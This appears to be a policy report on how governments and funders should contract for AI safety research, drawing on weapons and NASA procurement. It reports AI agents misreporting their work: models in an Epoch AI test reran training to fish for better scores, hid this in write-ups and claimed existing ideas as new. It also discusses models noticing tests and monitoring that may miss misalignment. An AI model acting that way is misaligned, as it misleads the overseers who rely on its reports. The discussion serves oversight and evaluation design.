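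NASA's James Webb Space Telescope also nearly doubled in cost under reimbursement, and it launched seven years later than NASA had planned in 2009. In 2018 a review board estimated that a few avoidable human errors, such as loose fasteners on the sunshield, had cost about $600 million. But Webb works very well, and no company would have agreed in 2009 to build it for a price NASA could afford. If NASA had held Northrop Grumman to the first estimate, it might have ended up with a failed program like the A-12.

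NASA's best results with fixed prices have come from flights to the International Space Station. In 2006 it offered SpaceX $278 million, paid as milestones were completed, toward a rocket and cargo capsule. It later raised the total to $396 million, and SpaceX reached the station in 2012. Using its cost model, NASA estimated that developing the rocket alone would have cost about $4 billion in the agency's usual way, or about $1.7 billion with a more commercial approach. The comparison makes the contract look somewhat better than it was, because SpaceX added its own money and hoped to sell the rocket to other customers. Another company in the program, Rocketplane Kistler, failed to raise enough private capital, and NASA dropped it after paying $32 million.

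NASA then bought crewed flights from two companies at fixed prices. SpaceX first carried astronauts in May 2020, about three years late. Boeing's first crewed test launched in June 2024, but its capsule returned empty because NASA didn't trust the thrusters. Boeing had recorded losses of about $2 billion on the program by early 2025. But NASA's inspector general reported in 2019 that the agency had agreed to pay Boeing $287 million above the fixed prices because it feared a gap in flights to the station.

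| Purchase | How the buyer paid | Original figure | Final or latest figure | Who bore the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C-5A | Price formula for development and production | $3.4 billion for 120 aircraft | About $4.5 billion for 81 | Mostly the Air Force; Lockheed lost $200 million |
| A-12 | Fixed-price incentive | $4.8 billion ceiling | $2.7 billion paid, no aircraft | The Navy, which recovered about $400 million in kind; the companies also had large losses |
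| KC-46 | Fixed-price incentive | $4.9 billion ceiling for development | More than $7 billion in losses for Boeing | Boeing |
| Sentinel | Cost reimbursement | $78 billion for the program | $141 billion (2024 estimate) | The Air Force |
| Webb telescope | Cost reimbursement | $5.0 billion (2009) | $9.7 billion | NASA |
| Boeing crew flights | Fixed price | $4.2 billion | About $2 billion in losses for Boeing | Boeing, apart from NASA's extra $287 million |
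| SpaceX crew flights | Fixed price | $2.6 billion | Delivered at roughly the agreed price | Neither side had a large overrun |

The two crew contracts are the best comparison in the table because they had the same buyer, task and type of contract. The price terms therefore can't explain why one company succeeded and the other struggled. SpaceX had a head start, since it was adapting a cargo capsule that had already flown to the station.

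Fixed prices did shift the cost of overruns from taxpayers to Boeing's shareholders. Boeing could absorb the losses because it is enormous. Lockheed couldn't absorb a much smaller loss in 1971, and a safety nonprofit with $1 million in reserve would have to stop work long before it had covered a serious overrun.

### Why the averages mislead

A few famous programs can't settle whether the type of contract matters, and larger samples are hard to interpret because different types of contract are used for different kinds of work. The Department of Defense's *Performance of the Defense Acquisition System, 2014* (2014) compared 166 major weapons contracts signed since 2000. After inflation, the median fixed-price contract cost 2% less than its starting figure, while the median contract of other types cost 17% more. This gap doesn't by itself show that fixed prices hold costs down, because the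 department used them for 73% of its spending on production but only 10% of its spending on development, where costs grow much more under any type of contract.

An invented example shows how much officials can distort the average overruns by choosing contract types according to difficulty. Suppose a buyer has 50 easy jobs, which always run 5% over budget, and 50 hard ones, which always run 40% over, whatever the contract type. Officials choose fixed prices for 45 of the easy jobs and five of the hard ones, and reimburse costs on the rest. The fixed-price jobs then run over by 8.5% on average and the reimbursed ones by 36.5%. The average overrun is more than four times as high under reimbursement, but the buyer would save nothing by switching to fixed prices.

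Arnold and colleagues call this *risk sorting*. They describe a second distortion, *risk offset*, in which a contractor who has to bear overruns negotiates a higher target cost. Suppose a job will cost $10 million under any contract. The contractor might estimate $9 million if the buyer repays its costs, but insist on $11 million if it has to share any overrun. The records would then show an 11% overrun in the first case and a 9% saving in the second. Nearly all the research measures cost growth from the agreed figure, so a contract with a padded target can look the same as a well-managed one.

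Early research on incentive contracts gives reason to suspect padding. A 1966 study found that costs grew by 6.3 percentage points less under incentive contracts than under cost plus fixed fee, and a 1968 study put the advantage of fixed-price incentive contracts at 5.1 points. Higher fees offset roughly half of the gain. If the incentives had caused the difference, contractors who bore a larger share of any overrun should have controlled their costs better, but neither study found that they did. A 2001 study did find this pattern, but in only 26 contracts.

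Comparisons that better account for difficulty mostly find that contract type has little or no effect. The Department of Defense analyzed development and early production contracts separately, with more than 430 in each group, and found no correlation in either group between broad contract type and cost or schedule growth. Arnold and colleagues found no significant relationship between contract type and cost performance in a different sample, of 294 contracts. Officials had reset the budgets of 80% of the firm-fixed-price contracts in that sample, the highest rate for any type, which suggests that the prices were often not very firm.

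Fixed-price contracts can also fail by ending early. *Avoiding Terminations, Single Offer Competition, and Costly Changes with Fixed-Price Contracts* (2015), by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, found that the Defense Department was more likely to terminate fixed-price contracts, but found no systematic difference in how often contracts changed or exceeded their cost ceilings. According to a War on the Rocks article on the research, fixed-price contracts ended in termination about twice as often. Termination can save a research buyer money if the project is hopeless, but a contract that ends because the supplier can't afford to continue may stop a project that would have succeeded.

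The best evidence for any kind of price incentive concerns sharing formulas. Among development contracts since 2000, the Department of Defense found these median increases:

| Type of development contract | Number | Growth in cost | Growth in price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula for sharing savings and overruns | 33 | 14% | 9% |
| Firm fixed price | 6 | 39% | 38% |
| Award fee, fixed fee and others | 44 | 27% | 21% |

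Contracts with a sharing formula could be fixed-price or cost-reimbursement, so the department concluded that the usual argument between those two categories is misguided. A firm price could rise by 38% because the parties renegotiate it whenever the buyer changes the work, and six contracts are too few to support a reliable conclusion. The results for formula contracts may also reflect which jobs get them. Officials can write a sharing formula only when they have a believable target cost, and jobs with one are less likely to run into unexpected costs.

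Arnold and colleagues point out that only a deliberate experiment could show whether incentive contracts reduce the actual cost. The Pentagon can't run one on aircraft carriers, but an AI safety institute that buys 40 similar evaluations could. It could randomly assign 20 of them a fixed price, then compare total payments, delays and the quality of the work between the two groups. Suppliers couldn't be allowed to choose their group, because the results might then reflect differences between the suppliers rather than the effect of the contract.

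### What troubled programs have in common

GAO compared 21 major weapons programs and found no clear link between contract type and results. This was a weak test, because all but four programs had used both fixed prices and reimbursement at some point. Results were much more closely linked to how much the Defense Department knew before it committed itself. In six of the programs, engineers completed and reviewed a preliminary design before full development began. The cost per unit fell by 13% on average in those programs and rose by 34% in the other 15. Schedules grew by 12% in the six programs and by 46% in the others. Programs that had finished at least 90% of their design drawings by a later review also did much better than the rest.

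Sorting could also explain part of this, because a simple radar is easier to design early than a complicated one and would probably have stayed closer to its budget anyway. But the individual programs suggest that early knowledge itself matters. The F-35 fighter entered development with immature technologies and an unstable design, and began production before engineers had fixed serious faults. By 2019 its cost per aircraft had risen by 75%. The Marine Corps changed the reliability requirements for a new radar a year after deciding to produce it, which contributed to a delay. The cost of each radar rose by 168%.

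The department still starts many programs too early. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) covers 104 of the department's most expensive programs, with planned spending of more than $2.4 trillion. Major programs now take more than 12 years on average to deliver a first usable capability. A faster route is supposed to take five years, but 18 of the 40 programs that entered it between 2018 and 2025 started with immature technologies. GAO recommended that programs on this route either start with mature technologies or develop the immature ones separately. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon continues to struggle with key weapons development timelines* (2026) notes that the department agreed. Among the programs it lists with significant delays is the Air Force's T-7 training jet, which Boeing is developing at a fixed price.

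Optimistic estimates are the other common cause of overruns, and tight budgets encourage them. The Department of Defense's *Performance of the Defense Acquisition System, 2015* (2015) summarizes research by the Institute for Defense Analyses, which found that unit costs later grew by about 30% for programs that set their first official cost estimates when money was scarce, compared with 10% for the others. When many programs compete for too little money, the ones with the most optimistic estimates have the best chance of approval. The same could easily happen in a competition as crowded as the Alignment Project's.

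Better decisions about when to begin each stage of a program seem to limit cost growth. David McNicol, also of the Institute for Defense Analyses, found that changes to the Pentagon's acquisition process in 1969 reduced average growth in unit costs. The main change required senior officials to review each program before it could enter its next stage, much as a program manager does with a go/no-go decision. A buyer can add such a review to any type of contract.

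For safety evaluations, the equivalent of mature technology is a test that already runs reliably on existing models. This is another reason to pay for a trial before ordering the full set. In alignment research, the immature technology is usually what the buyer wants.

### How an overrun looks in research

The weapons record applies only partly to research grants, because a grant usually has a fixed budget. When the Webb telescope ran over budget, NASA asked Congress for more money and eventually got a complete telescope. A laboratory with a $1 million grant stops when it has spent the $1 million, so the funder's accounts show no overrun even if the research is unfinished.

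Suppose the laboratory planned five experiments at $200,000 each, and each one actually costs $300,000. It completes three and has $100,000 left, which is too little for a fourth. The cost per experiment has risen by 50%, but the funder sees only a report with three results instead of five. In general, if costs rise by a fraction *g* and the budget stays the same, the money buys

1 / (1 + *g*)

of the planned work. An overrun like Webb's, about 95%, would leave a grant-funded team with 51% of what it had promised. Half of a planned set of test results may still be worth having. Half of a training method probably isn't, so a funder can lose nearly everything on a project that spent exactly what it was supposed to.

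Overruns can also appear as delay. If a two-year project takes three years and the funder gives more time but no more money, someone else bears the cost of the third year. The university or another grant may cover it, or a doctoral student may keep working after the stipend ends. Suppose the funder gave $1 million and the extra year costs $400,000. The project has cost $1.4 million, but the funder's records still show $1 million. Anyone who compared grants with contracts using only the funder's spending would conclude that grants never run over.

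Unlike most safety researchers, weapons makers also have a reason to accept losses in development. Arnold and colleagues explain that defense companies earn most of their profit from production, and may sacrifice money in development to win production work. Boeing, for example, expected to sell the Air Force 179 tankers. A nonprofit that develops a way to detect deception will probably publish it and sell nothing, so it can't recover a loss through later sales. It therefore has less reason to bid too low for a fixed-price contract, but it also has no reason to finish the work at its own expense once the money has run out.

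Everyone knew that a tanker like the KC-46 could be built, so a fixed price could make Boeing pay billions to finish it. But no amount of the supplier's money would produce a reliable deception detector if the idea behind it were wrong. The A-12 is a better comparison for that case, and its buyer ended up with no aircraft and a lawsuit that lasted more than 20 years.

Funders could learn how large research overruns are if they recorded each team's planned experiments and dates at the start, then compared them with what the team delivered. AISI already receives milestone reports from its Alignment Project teams. If it published the planned and actual dates for its 60 or so projects, including those that dropped part of their plans, other funders could use them to estimate overruns on future projects. AISI would need to assure teams that missed dates won't count against them, or they will start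 promising less.

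## Can the buyer recognize a good result?

Milestone dates show whether a team delivered, but not whether the work was good. Every payment that depends on an outcome, from a firm fixed price to a prize, relies on the buyer to tell a real success from something that only looks like one, and a buyer who can't will pay for either.

### Paying for what the buyer can count

In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) explain why employers often pay fixed wages even when they have good measures of output and their workers respond strongly to incentives. They argue that most jobs include several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure, and that a strong reward for a measured task draws effort away from the rest. A teacher whose pay depends on test scores will spend less time encouraging curiosity. Similarly, a contestant for a prize with badly chosen criteria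 will work to meet those criteria and neglect what they leave out.

Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 hours for producing safety tests. Writing a test takes 5 hours, and checking that it measures the intended danger takes another 15. A checked test is worth $10,000 to the buyer and an unchecked one $1,000, but the buyer can't tell them apart on delivery. If the laboratory checks everything, it delivers 50 tests worth $500,000. If the buyer offers $2,000 per test, the laboratory earns $100 an hour by checking its tests and $400 an hour by not checking them, so it delivers 200 unchecked tests. The buyer pays $400,000 for tests worth $200,000.

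A smaller reward would do less harm. The staff care about their work and their reputation. If this makes each checked test worth $900 to them on top of any payment, they will keep checking as long as the buyer pays less than $300 per test. The buyer should cover most of the laboratory's costs with a fixed payment and offer at most a small bonus for each test.

Holmstrom and Milgrom's mathematics extends the earlier formula for the share of the cost that a contractor should bear. Saving money is now the measured task, and care over quality is the unmeasured one. Let *v* be the value to the buyer of a unit of care, compared with a dollar saved. Let *s* be how strongly the two tasks compete for the contractor's attention, from 0 (not at all) to just under 1 (almost completely). In a simple case, the best share is

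*b* = (1 − *s* × *v*) / (1 + *r* × *k* × *σ*² × (1 − *s*²))

For the most predictable job in the earlier table, the old formula gave a share of 50%. If *s* is 0.5 and *v* is 1.5, the share falls to 14%. If *v* is 2, it falls to zero and the buyer should reimburse the cost. Fear of risk explains little of this drop, because the share also falls for a company that is indifferent to risk. The old formula would give that company a firm fixed price, but the new one has it bear only 25% of the cost when *v* is 1.5.

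The model assumes that the supplier takes some care even when it isn't rewarded for it. Many safety researchers do, but a firm that cares only about money would do as little as possible for a fixed payment. Holmstrom and Milgrom also recommend dividing jobs so that one worker gets the tasks that are easy to measure and another gets the rest. An agency could pay one firm for each test run and pay a second firm a fixed fee to examine what the tests measure.

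### Tests that wear out

Even a careful inspection on delivery may not protect the buyer of an evaluation. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems for AI models to fix, became a standard measure of coding ability after OpenAI released it in August 2024. OpenAI had started with 1,699 problems and had three software engineers review each one, for a total of about 5,100 reviews, which few buyers of safety tests could afford.

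Eighteen months later the company gave up on the benchmark. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that one of its models had often failed. At least six engineers examined each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems, or about 82. Some tests accepted only a function name that the problem description never mentioned, and others checked for features that nobody had asked for. The faulty problems make up 16% of the whole set, so a model that had never seen the answers could hardly score above 84%. The best models had already reached 80.9%.

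Many models had seen some of the answers, because the problems came from public software projects that AI developers use as training data. Every leading model that OpenAI tested could reproduce some of the original fixes or details of the problem descriptions. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. A higher score could therefore come from better programming or from remembering the answers. The research group Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*.

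OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, then withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. Leading models had gone from solving 23.3% of the public tasks to 80.3% in eight months. A $2 million benchmark costs the buyer about $111,000 per useful month if it stays useful for 18 months, and $250,000 if it stays useful for eight. An agency may do better to pay a supplier to replace tasks that are no longer useful every few months than to order one large set.

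AI agents now make such audits cheaper, but they miss some faults. Researchers working with agents judged 200 of the SWE-Bench Pro tasks to be broken, while engineers who reviewed the same suspicious tasks found 249. The two groups disagreed most about tests so lax that an incomplete solution could pass. The engineers found this fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks and the researchers in 4.1%. This would be the worst fault to miss in a safety evaluation, because a dangerous model could pass.

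Even a flawless test stops being informative when models pass all of it. In June 2026, METR (2026) used 38 of its hardest software tasks to test Claude Mythos 5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR said it would need more hard tasks to do so by testing alone. An agency that had ordered such a limit would have received an honest report without one, and would have had to decide whether to pay.

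### A verdict of low risk

An evaluator can reach the right verdict by a method that would have given the same verdict if the model were dangerous. In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic gave a low rating to the risk from misalignment, meaning models that pursue goals their developers did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes assessed this part of the report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026). Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models had limited abilities, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

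An invented example shows why that doubt matters to a buyer. Suppose one model in ten is dangerous, and an evaluation clears 95% of the safe ones. If it also clears 10% of the dangerous models, a cleared model has a 1.2% chance of being dangerous. If it clears 60% of them, the chance is 6.6%, not much lower than the 10% before the evaluation. The two evaluations would produce identical reports on most models and might cost the same. One reason to fear the second case, which Anthropic itself lists, is that its models may notice tests more often than it believes.

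Jurkovic and colleagues worked from an internal version of the report, which included examples missing from the public version. Those examples led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact their review but did neither.

Anthropic did redact a later review. In a separate assessment of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's own research, METR saw far more of the company's private data. But according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agrees that the risk was low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning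 threshold. Outsiders can't check either judgment. Before signing a contract for a review like this, a government should settle whether its own staff may see the material withheld from the public.

### What counts as an explanation

Interpretability researchers disagree about what a good explanation of a model would look like, whereas people who test models for dangerous abilities at least roughly agree on what they want to find. The history of *sparse autoencoders* shows this disagreement. Researchers use these tools to break a network's internal activity into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at once, hoping that each feature matches a concept people understand. They commonly scored the tools on how few features they used at once and how accurately those features reproduced the original activity. A buyer could easily have written both scores into a contract.

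In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that the autoencoders did worse than a *linear probe* on the practical task of detecting harmful intent in users' requests, particularly on kinds of requests that were missing from the training data. A linear probe is a much simpler classifier that researchers train directly on the network's activity. The team cut back its research on autoencoders. A supplier could thus have met both targets in the contract with a tool that was worse than a simpler alternative.

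Defenders of autoencoders reply that a probe works only if researchers already know what to look for, whereas an autoencoder may find a concept nobody had thought of. They may be right, but a buyer who accepts this argument can no longer judge an autoencoder by how well it detects known behavior and needs another test.

Newer tools also change what counts as a feature. A sparse autoencoder represents each feature as a single direction in the network's activity. The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico* describes a method that instead uses a few dimensions to represent a rabbit in a model that processes images, with the ears and face in different places. A contract that scored tools on how few features they used would need rewriting before it could be used to compare the two methods.

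Dan Balsam, chief technology officer of the interpretability company Goodfire, told The Cognitive Revolution that he expects no single tool to win because different parts of a network will need different ones. If he is right, a funder that writes a measure favoring one tool into a contract would shut out the others. The funder would be safer specifying a job, such as finding hidden flaws in a model, and requiring the tool to beat the simplest available method. DeepMind set this kind of test when it compared a tool with a linear probe.

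### Research by AI agents

A supplier may also deliver research done by AI agents. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch AI tested whether two models could invent a training method as good as one in a recent paper that neither had seen. Each model had 3,000 hours of processor time for experiments. After an adjustment for slower training, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the paper's improvement. Claude Fable 5's method brought no real improvement.

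The models' write-ups made their work look better than it was. Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the best scores. Fable 5 described the reruns in its transcript as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Both models also presented existing ideas as new. Epoch AI's staff had to check every result themselves, and a buyer would have to do the same.

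A supplier can get an impressive result without improving its method by running it repeatedly and reporting only the best score. If the scores of identical runs vary with a standard deviation of one percentage point, the best of ten runs will on average be about 1.5 points above the mean. A buyer can catch this fairly cheaply by running the final method several times from scratch, provided the contract requires the supplier to hand over its code and a log of every run.

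Bad judgment is more expensive to catch. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each. The agents did all the engineering without help. The papers' original authors scored the results 2 and 1 out of 6 and rejected both. They objected, among other things, that the conclusions did not follow from the evidence. The agents had tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets and presented the failures as substantial findings.

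The agents had also asked other AI systems for dozens of reviews. None recommended acceptance, and many raised the same objections that the human authors did later. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats. These reviews are mildly encouraging for a buyer, because they suggest that an AI reviewer may be good enough to reject the worst deliveries before an expert has to read them.

The authors were unusually well qualified to judge the papers, since they had spent months on the same questions, but they knew an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. Two papers are a small sample, and developers have since released stronger models. The study is more useful as a measure of how much expert time a proper acceptance test takes, since each review took days.

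A contract could rely on peer review and make payment depend on a conference accepting the paper. This would be cheaper for the buyer but unreliable, as Kirgis and colleagues describe. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, has twice tested its process by having two committees review the same set of papers separately. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and repeating the process would have led to the rejection of about half of the accepted papers. If a weak paper has a 20% chance of acceptance at any one conference, a team that submits it to five in turn has a 67% chance of getting it accepted somewhere. AI agents can also write more weak papers for very little money.

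### Ways to check the work

Buyers can plant faults that only they know about. This works best for interpretability tools, and it can also test an evaluator. An agency might train a model to hide a harmless ability and see whether the evaluator finds it, which would measure the weakness that METR suspected in Anthropic's methods. It takes more faults than one might expect. If a tool finds all *n* of them, the buyer can be 95% confident that it would find at least 90% of similar faults only if

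0.9ⁿ ≤ 0.05

The acceptance test requires 29 planted faults. If each costs $20,000 to build and check, the test costs $580,000. The buyer also can't safely reuse a fault once the supplier knows about it, and the result applies only to faults like the ones the buyer planted.

Held-back tests are better suited to training methods, and to evaluations that an agency wants to reuse. Suppose the buyer gives the supplier 300 tasks and keeps another 100 of the same kind. If a new training method brings a model to 80% on the first set and 65% on the second, the gap is nearly three times its standard error, so the supplier has probably fitted the method to the tasks it saw. With so few tasks, a five-point gap could easily be due to chance. OpenAI recommends tasks that specialists write privately and trained reviewers grade, but admits that this takes a lot of resources. The tasks also become less secret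 with use, because an agency that runs them on a developer's servers is showing them to the developer.

For experimental alignment research, the buyer can pay a rival team to repeat the work. Suppose repeating the main experiments of a $1 million project costs $300,000. Repeating one project in four, chosen at random, would cost an average of $75,000 per project. But if the rival team catches 80% of the exaggerated results it checks, the overall chance of catching one is only 20%. Only a penalty of more than $1 million, the whole price of the project, would deter a supplier that gains $200,000 by exaggerating. Most of that penalty would have to come from lost grants and a damaged reputation. The rival may also be too eager to find fault, so both teams should agree beforehand on what would count as a successful repeat.

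A buyer can also delay part of the payment until somebody uses the result. This suits software with an obvious user, such as an institute that would run an interpretability tool on every new model. Suppose the buyer holds back $300,000 for two years. A nonprofit that has to borrow that sum at 10% pays $63,000 in interest. If there is a 40% chance that the need disappears before anyone uses the result, the delayed payment is worth $180,000 on average before interest, and the nonprofit would have to ask for $500,000 instead of $300,000 to make up for that risk. An agency may also keep a mediocre tool because its staff are used to it, so use doesn't prove quality.

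In theoretical alignment research, software can easily confirm that a formal proof follows from its assumptions, but an expert still has to judge whether those assumptions describe any real model.

All these checks are weakest for alignment methods meant for models that don't exist yet. DARPA's Quantum Benchmarking Initiative can send experts to test a machine, but nobody can run a method on a model that a developer will build in 2029. The buyer can test it on today's best model and again on each stronger one, but that might take years, and few teams could wait that long to be paid. Holmstrom and Milgrom's argument for weak rewards is also strongest here, because a large bonus for today's score would encourage the team to concentrate on today's model.

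## Are there enough independent suppliers?

A buyer can pay a rival team to repeat an experiment only if a capable rival exists. Without one, the buyer also has little defense against a high price and can't credibly threaten not to renew a contract. Evaluators also need to be independent of the companies whose models they test, because otherwise their verdicts are worth little.

A standard auction model shows what each extra bidder is worth. Suppose each supplier's cost falls somewhere between *L* and *H*, with every figure equally likely, and the suppliers' costs are unrelated. The cheapest supplier wins, and the second-lowest cost sets the price. With *n* bidders, the buyer pays on average

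*L* + 2(*H* − *L*) / (*n* + 1)

If costs range from £4 million to £6 million and the buyer will pay up to £6 million, a lone bidder can charge the full £6 million. Two bidders bring the average price down to £5.33 million, five to £4.67 million and 18 to £4.21 million. Adding a second bidder saves the buyer about £670,000, more than adding the sixth through eighteenth combined.

### AISI's outside contracts

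AISI's parent department, DSIT, has bought outside work for the institute both with and without competition. The table includes two contracts for *red teaming* or similar work, in which people attack a model to find its weaknesses.

| Work | Supplier and date | Value before tax | Procedure | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research and evaluations on cyber and autonomous capabilities | Rethink Priorities UK, July 2025 | £5 million | Competition, 18 bids | Purchase through the government's AI supplier list |
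| Red teaming with human experts | Turing Innovations, March 2024 | £160,750 | Direct award, one bid | Only this supplier could do it, for technical reasons |
| Evaluation of AI safety guardrails | Trail of Bits, January 2024 | £255,600 | Direct award, one bid | Only this supplier could do it, for technical reasons |
| Cyber evaluation and advice | Pattern Labs, January 2024 | £293,151 | Direct award | None |
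| International AI Safety Report, 2025–26 | Mila, May 2025 | £720,000 | Direct award | The writers must answer to the report's chair, and the work needs a specialist recruiter |
| Review of AISI's risk assessment methods | SaferAI, October 2025 | £63,543 | Direct award, one bid | No competition, for technical reasons |

DSIT's *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities* (2025) is the best evidence that a market exists. Small or medium-sized organizations submitted 13 of the 18 bids, and one of them won. The contract's total value was higher than DSIT's first estimate of £2.5 million. DSIT gave no reason for the increase, so it may have bought more work.

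In that competition, price counted for 20 points out of 100, quality for 70 and social value for 10. Under a common scoring rule, the cheapest bid gets all 20 price points and the others get proportionally fewer. A bidder that charged 25% more than the cheapest would then lose only four points, which a slightly better proposal could win back. Giving price so little weight makes sense when a cheap evaluation may be worthless, but it means 18 bids won't push the price down as far as the auction model predicts.

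The direct awards are weak evidence that suppliers are scarce, because a department that approaches one supplier will get one bid. DSIT's *AI Safety Guardrails Evaluation* (2024) and *Assisted Model Security Red Teaming with Human Experts* (2024) both give "technical reasons" without explaining them. About 18 months after the first of these awards, 18 organizations bid for related work. The market may have grown in the meantime, partly because AISI's evaluation fund was paying outsiders to write tests. Or some of those bidders may have been available in 2024 but never asked to bid.

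DSIT's *International Resource* (2025) gives a much fuller explanation. Ministers had appointed the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to chair the report, and DSIT wanted the writers to be accountable to him, so it hired them through Mila, the Canadian institute he directed, which had also helped deliver the earlier reports. The reasoning is sound, but it shows how a buyer can leave itself with a single supplier through an earlier decision unrelated to price. Mila had no competitors mainly because the government had already chosen the chair.

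A contract can be too small to justify competitive bidding. If five bidders each spend £10,000 on a proposal for the £63,543 review, they spend £50,000 between them. DSIT could reasonably avoid that, although the reason it gave in *Justification* (2025) was technical. The larger problem is that AISI was paying for a review of its own methods. A reviewer that hopes for more work from AISI has some reason to be gentle, as does an evaluator paid by the AI company it evaluates.

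A supplier without rivals also has more bargaining power when the buyer wants more work. DSIT extended the Pattern Labs contract and raised its value by half, from £195,434, within three months of the award (DSIT, 2024). The extra money may have bought extra work at a fair price, but DSIT had no competing bid to compare the price with.

The five direct awards in the table total about £1.5 million, less than a third of the contract that DSIT put out to competition. But DSIT also awarded the £10.5 million Centre for AI Measurement contract directly, which brings the total for direct awards to about £12 million, more than the competed contract.

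### The EU tender

The European Commission's AI Office enforces the EU's rules for developers of general-purpose AI models and has hired contractors to help assess the risks. The Commission's tender notice, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, divides the work into six lots that suppliers could bid for separately. Five cover particular risks, and their contractors run workshops, build evaluation tools private to the Commission, carry out red teaming on request and brief officials on new developments. The sixth pays for software to test AI agents.

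The total was €9.08 million when the AI Office announced the tender, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. It had risen to €9.33 million by the call for bids in July 2025, according to licitatia.ro's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a tender listing. The table gives the lead contractors for three lots and uses the earlier values, which SamuelK (2025) broke down by lot in *Your AI Safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M*.

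| Lot | Early value | Contractors |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | €1.8 million | FAR.AI, with SecureBio and SaferAI |
| 2. Cyber offense | €2 million | Capgemini, with Wavestone and LNE |
| 3. Loss of control | €1.8 million | – |
| 4. Harmful manipulation | €1.2 million | FAR.AI as a subcontractor |
| 5. Sociotechnical risks, such as discrimination | €1.2 million | Technopolis, with TNO, Algorithm Audit, WIK-Consult and Spark |
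| 6. Software for testing agents | €1.08 million | – |

SamuelK, who works for a firm that helps organizations bid for EU contracts, complained that AI tenders routinely went to the same consultants, who knew the paperwork but not the subject. The results partly contradict him, since FAR.AI, which leads the first lot, is a nonprofit that specializes in AI safety. But Capgemini is a large consultancy, and Technopolis Group's *AI safety project work the European Commission’s AI Office* (2026) mentions that the firm had already helped the AI Office prepare its code of practice for AI developers. That experience is useful, but it also gives the firm an advantage over newcomers.

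Splitting the tender into lots let smaller organizations compete, but some organizations teamed up, which reduced the number of possible rivals. FAR.AI's *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026) lists three members and three subcontractors, some of which might otherwise have bid against each other. Based on the early figure, they share €1.8 million over three years, an average of €100,000 a year each. That would pay for perhaps one specialist, so most of them need other income, and the AI companies have the most money to offer.

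The same specialists also work for several governments. SaferAI reviewed AISI's methods and joined the EU consortium. SecureBio (2026) describes the EU work as its second major government contract for biological evaluations, after one from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), since renamed CAISSI. It plans to bring existing tests, including one on virology, into the Commission's framework. Reusing a good test saves money, but if the test misses a danger, two governments may both miss it and each treat the other's result as confirmation.

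The cyber contract took longest to become public. Capgemini (2026) announced its selection on November 5, nine months after FAR.AI and Technopolis announced theirs. *Capgemini to lead EU consortium for AI safety and cyber risk assessment* (Woollacott, 2026) describes tasks that match the cyber lot's, including testing whether models can find and exploit software flaws.

### Access as bargaining power

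Even an evaluator that takes no money from AI companies usually needs their permission to test a model before release. A company that dislikes a report can withdraw that permission, or next time grant it too late for careful testing.

Suppose a government pays an evaluator $2 million a year to test models from four companies, or $500,000 for each. The evaluator finds something embarrassing in one company's model. Softening the report would cost it $100,000 in lost reputation, while losing access to the company's models would cost it the $500,000. If it thinks the chance of losing access is above 20%, it gains by softening the report. If the company also buys $1 million of other work from the evaluator, which it would lose too, the threshold falls to about 7%. The evaluator can work this out itself, so the company doesn't need to threaten it.

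AISI's 17 days without new models showed that a government institute can be exposed too. The EU has the strongest remedy. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims* (Martino Lena, 2026) explains that since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures. The AI Office's contractors should therefore depend less on a company's goodwill. But Lena points out that developers still largely decide what counts as safe and when they have tested enough, and don't have to disclose those choices.

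Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside AI companies, and the European Commission's *Call for participants* asks experts for advice on "embedded" evaluations. Evaluators inside a company would see much more than those who question its model from outside, but they would also spend their days with the staff whose work they have to criticize.

### What a contract can protect

Where the law gives no right of access, the contract has to provide one. It can list what the evaluator will receive and the date for each item: model versions, including any without safeguards, a set number of queries, and internal records. It can also require the company to give 60 days' notice before withdrawing access, so the evaluator can finish the current tests. The company can still decline to renew the contract the following year.

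Publication rights matter because a company that can approve reports one by one can distort the overall record, even if every published report is accurate. Suppose evaluators write 20 reports and five are unfavorable. If companies block three of those five, the public sees 17 reports, of which 12% are unfavorable instead of 25%. Companies have good reasons to remove trade secrets and instructions for attacks. A better clause gives them 30 days to request specific cuts and lets the evaluator state publicly how much was removed and whether the removed material supported the conclusion. In one of METR's reviews of Anthropic, for example, readers could at least learn that Anthropic had removed important evidence.

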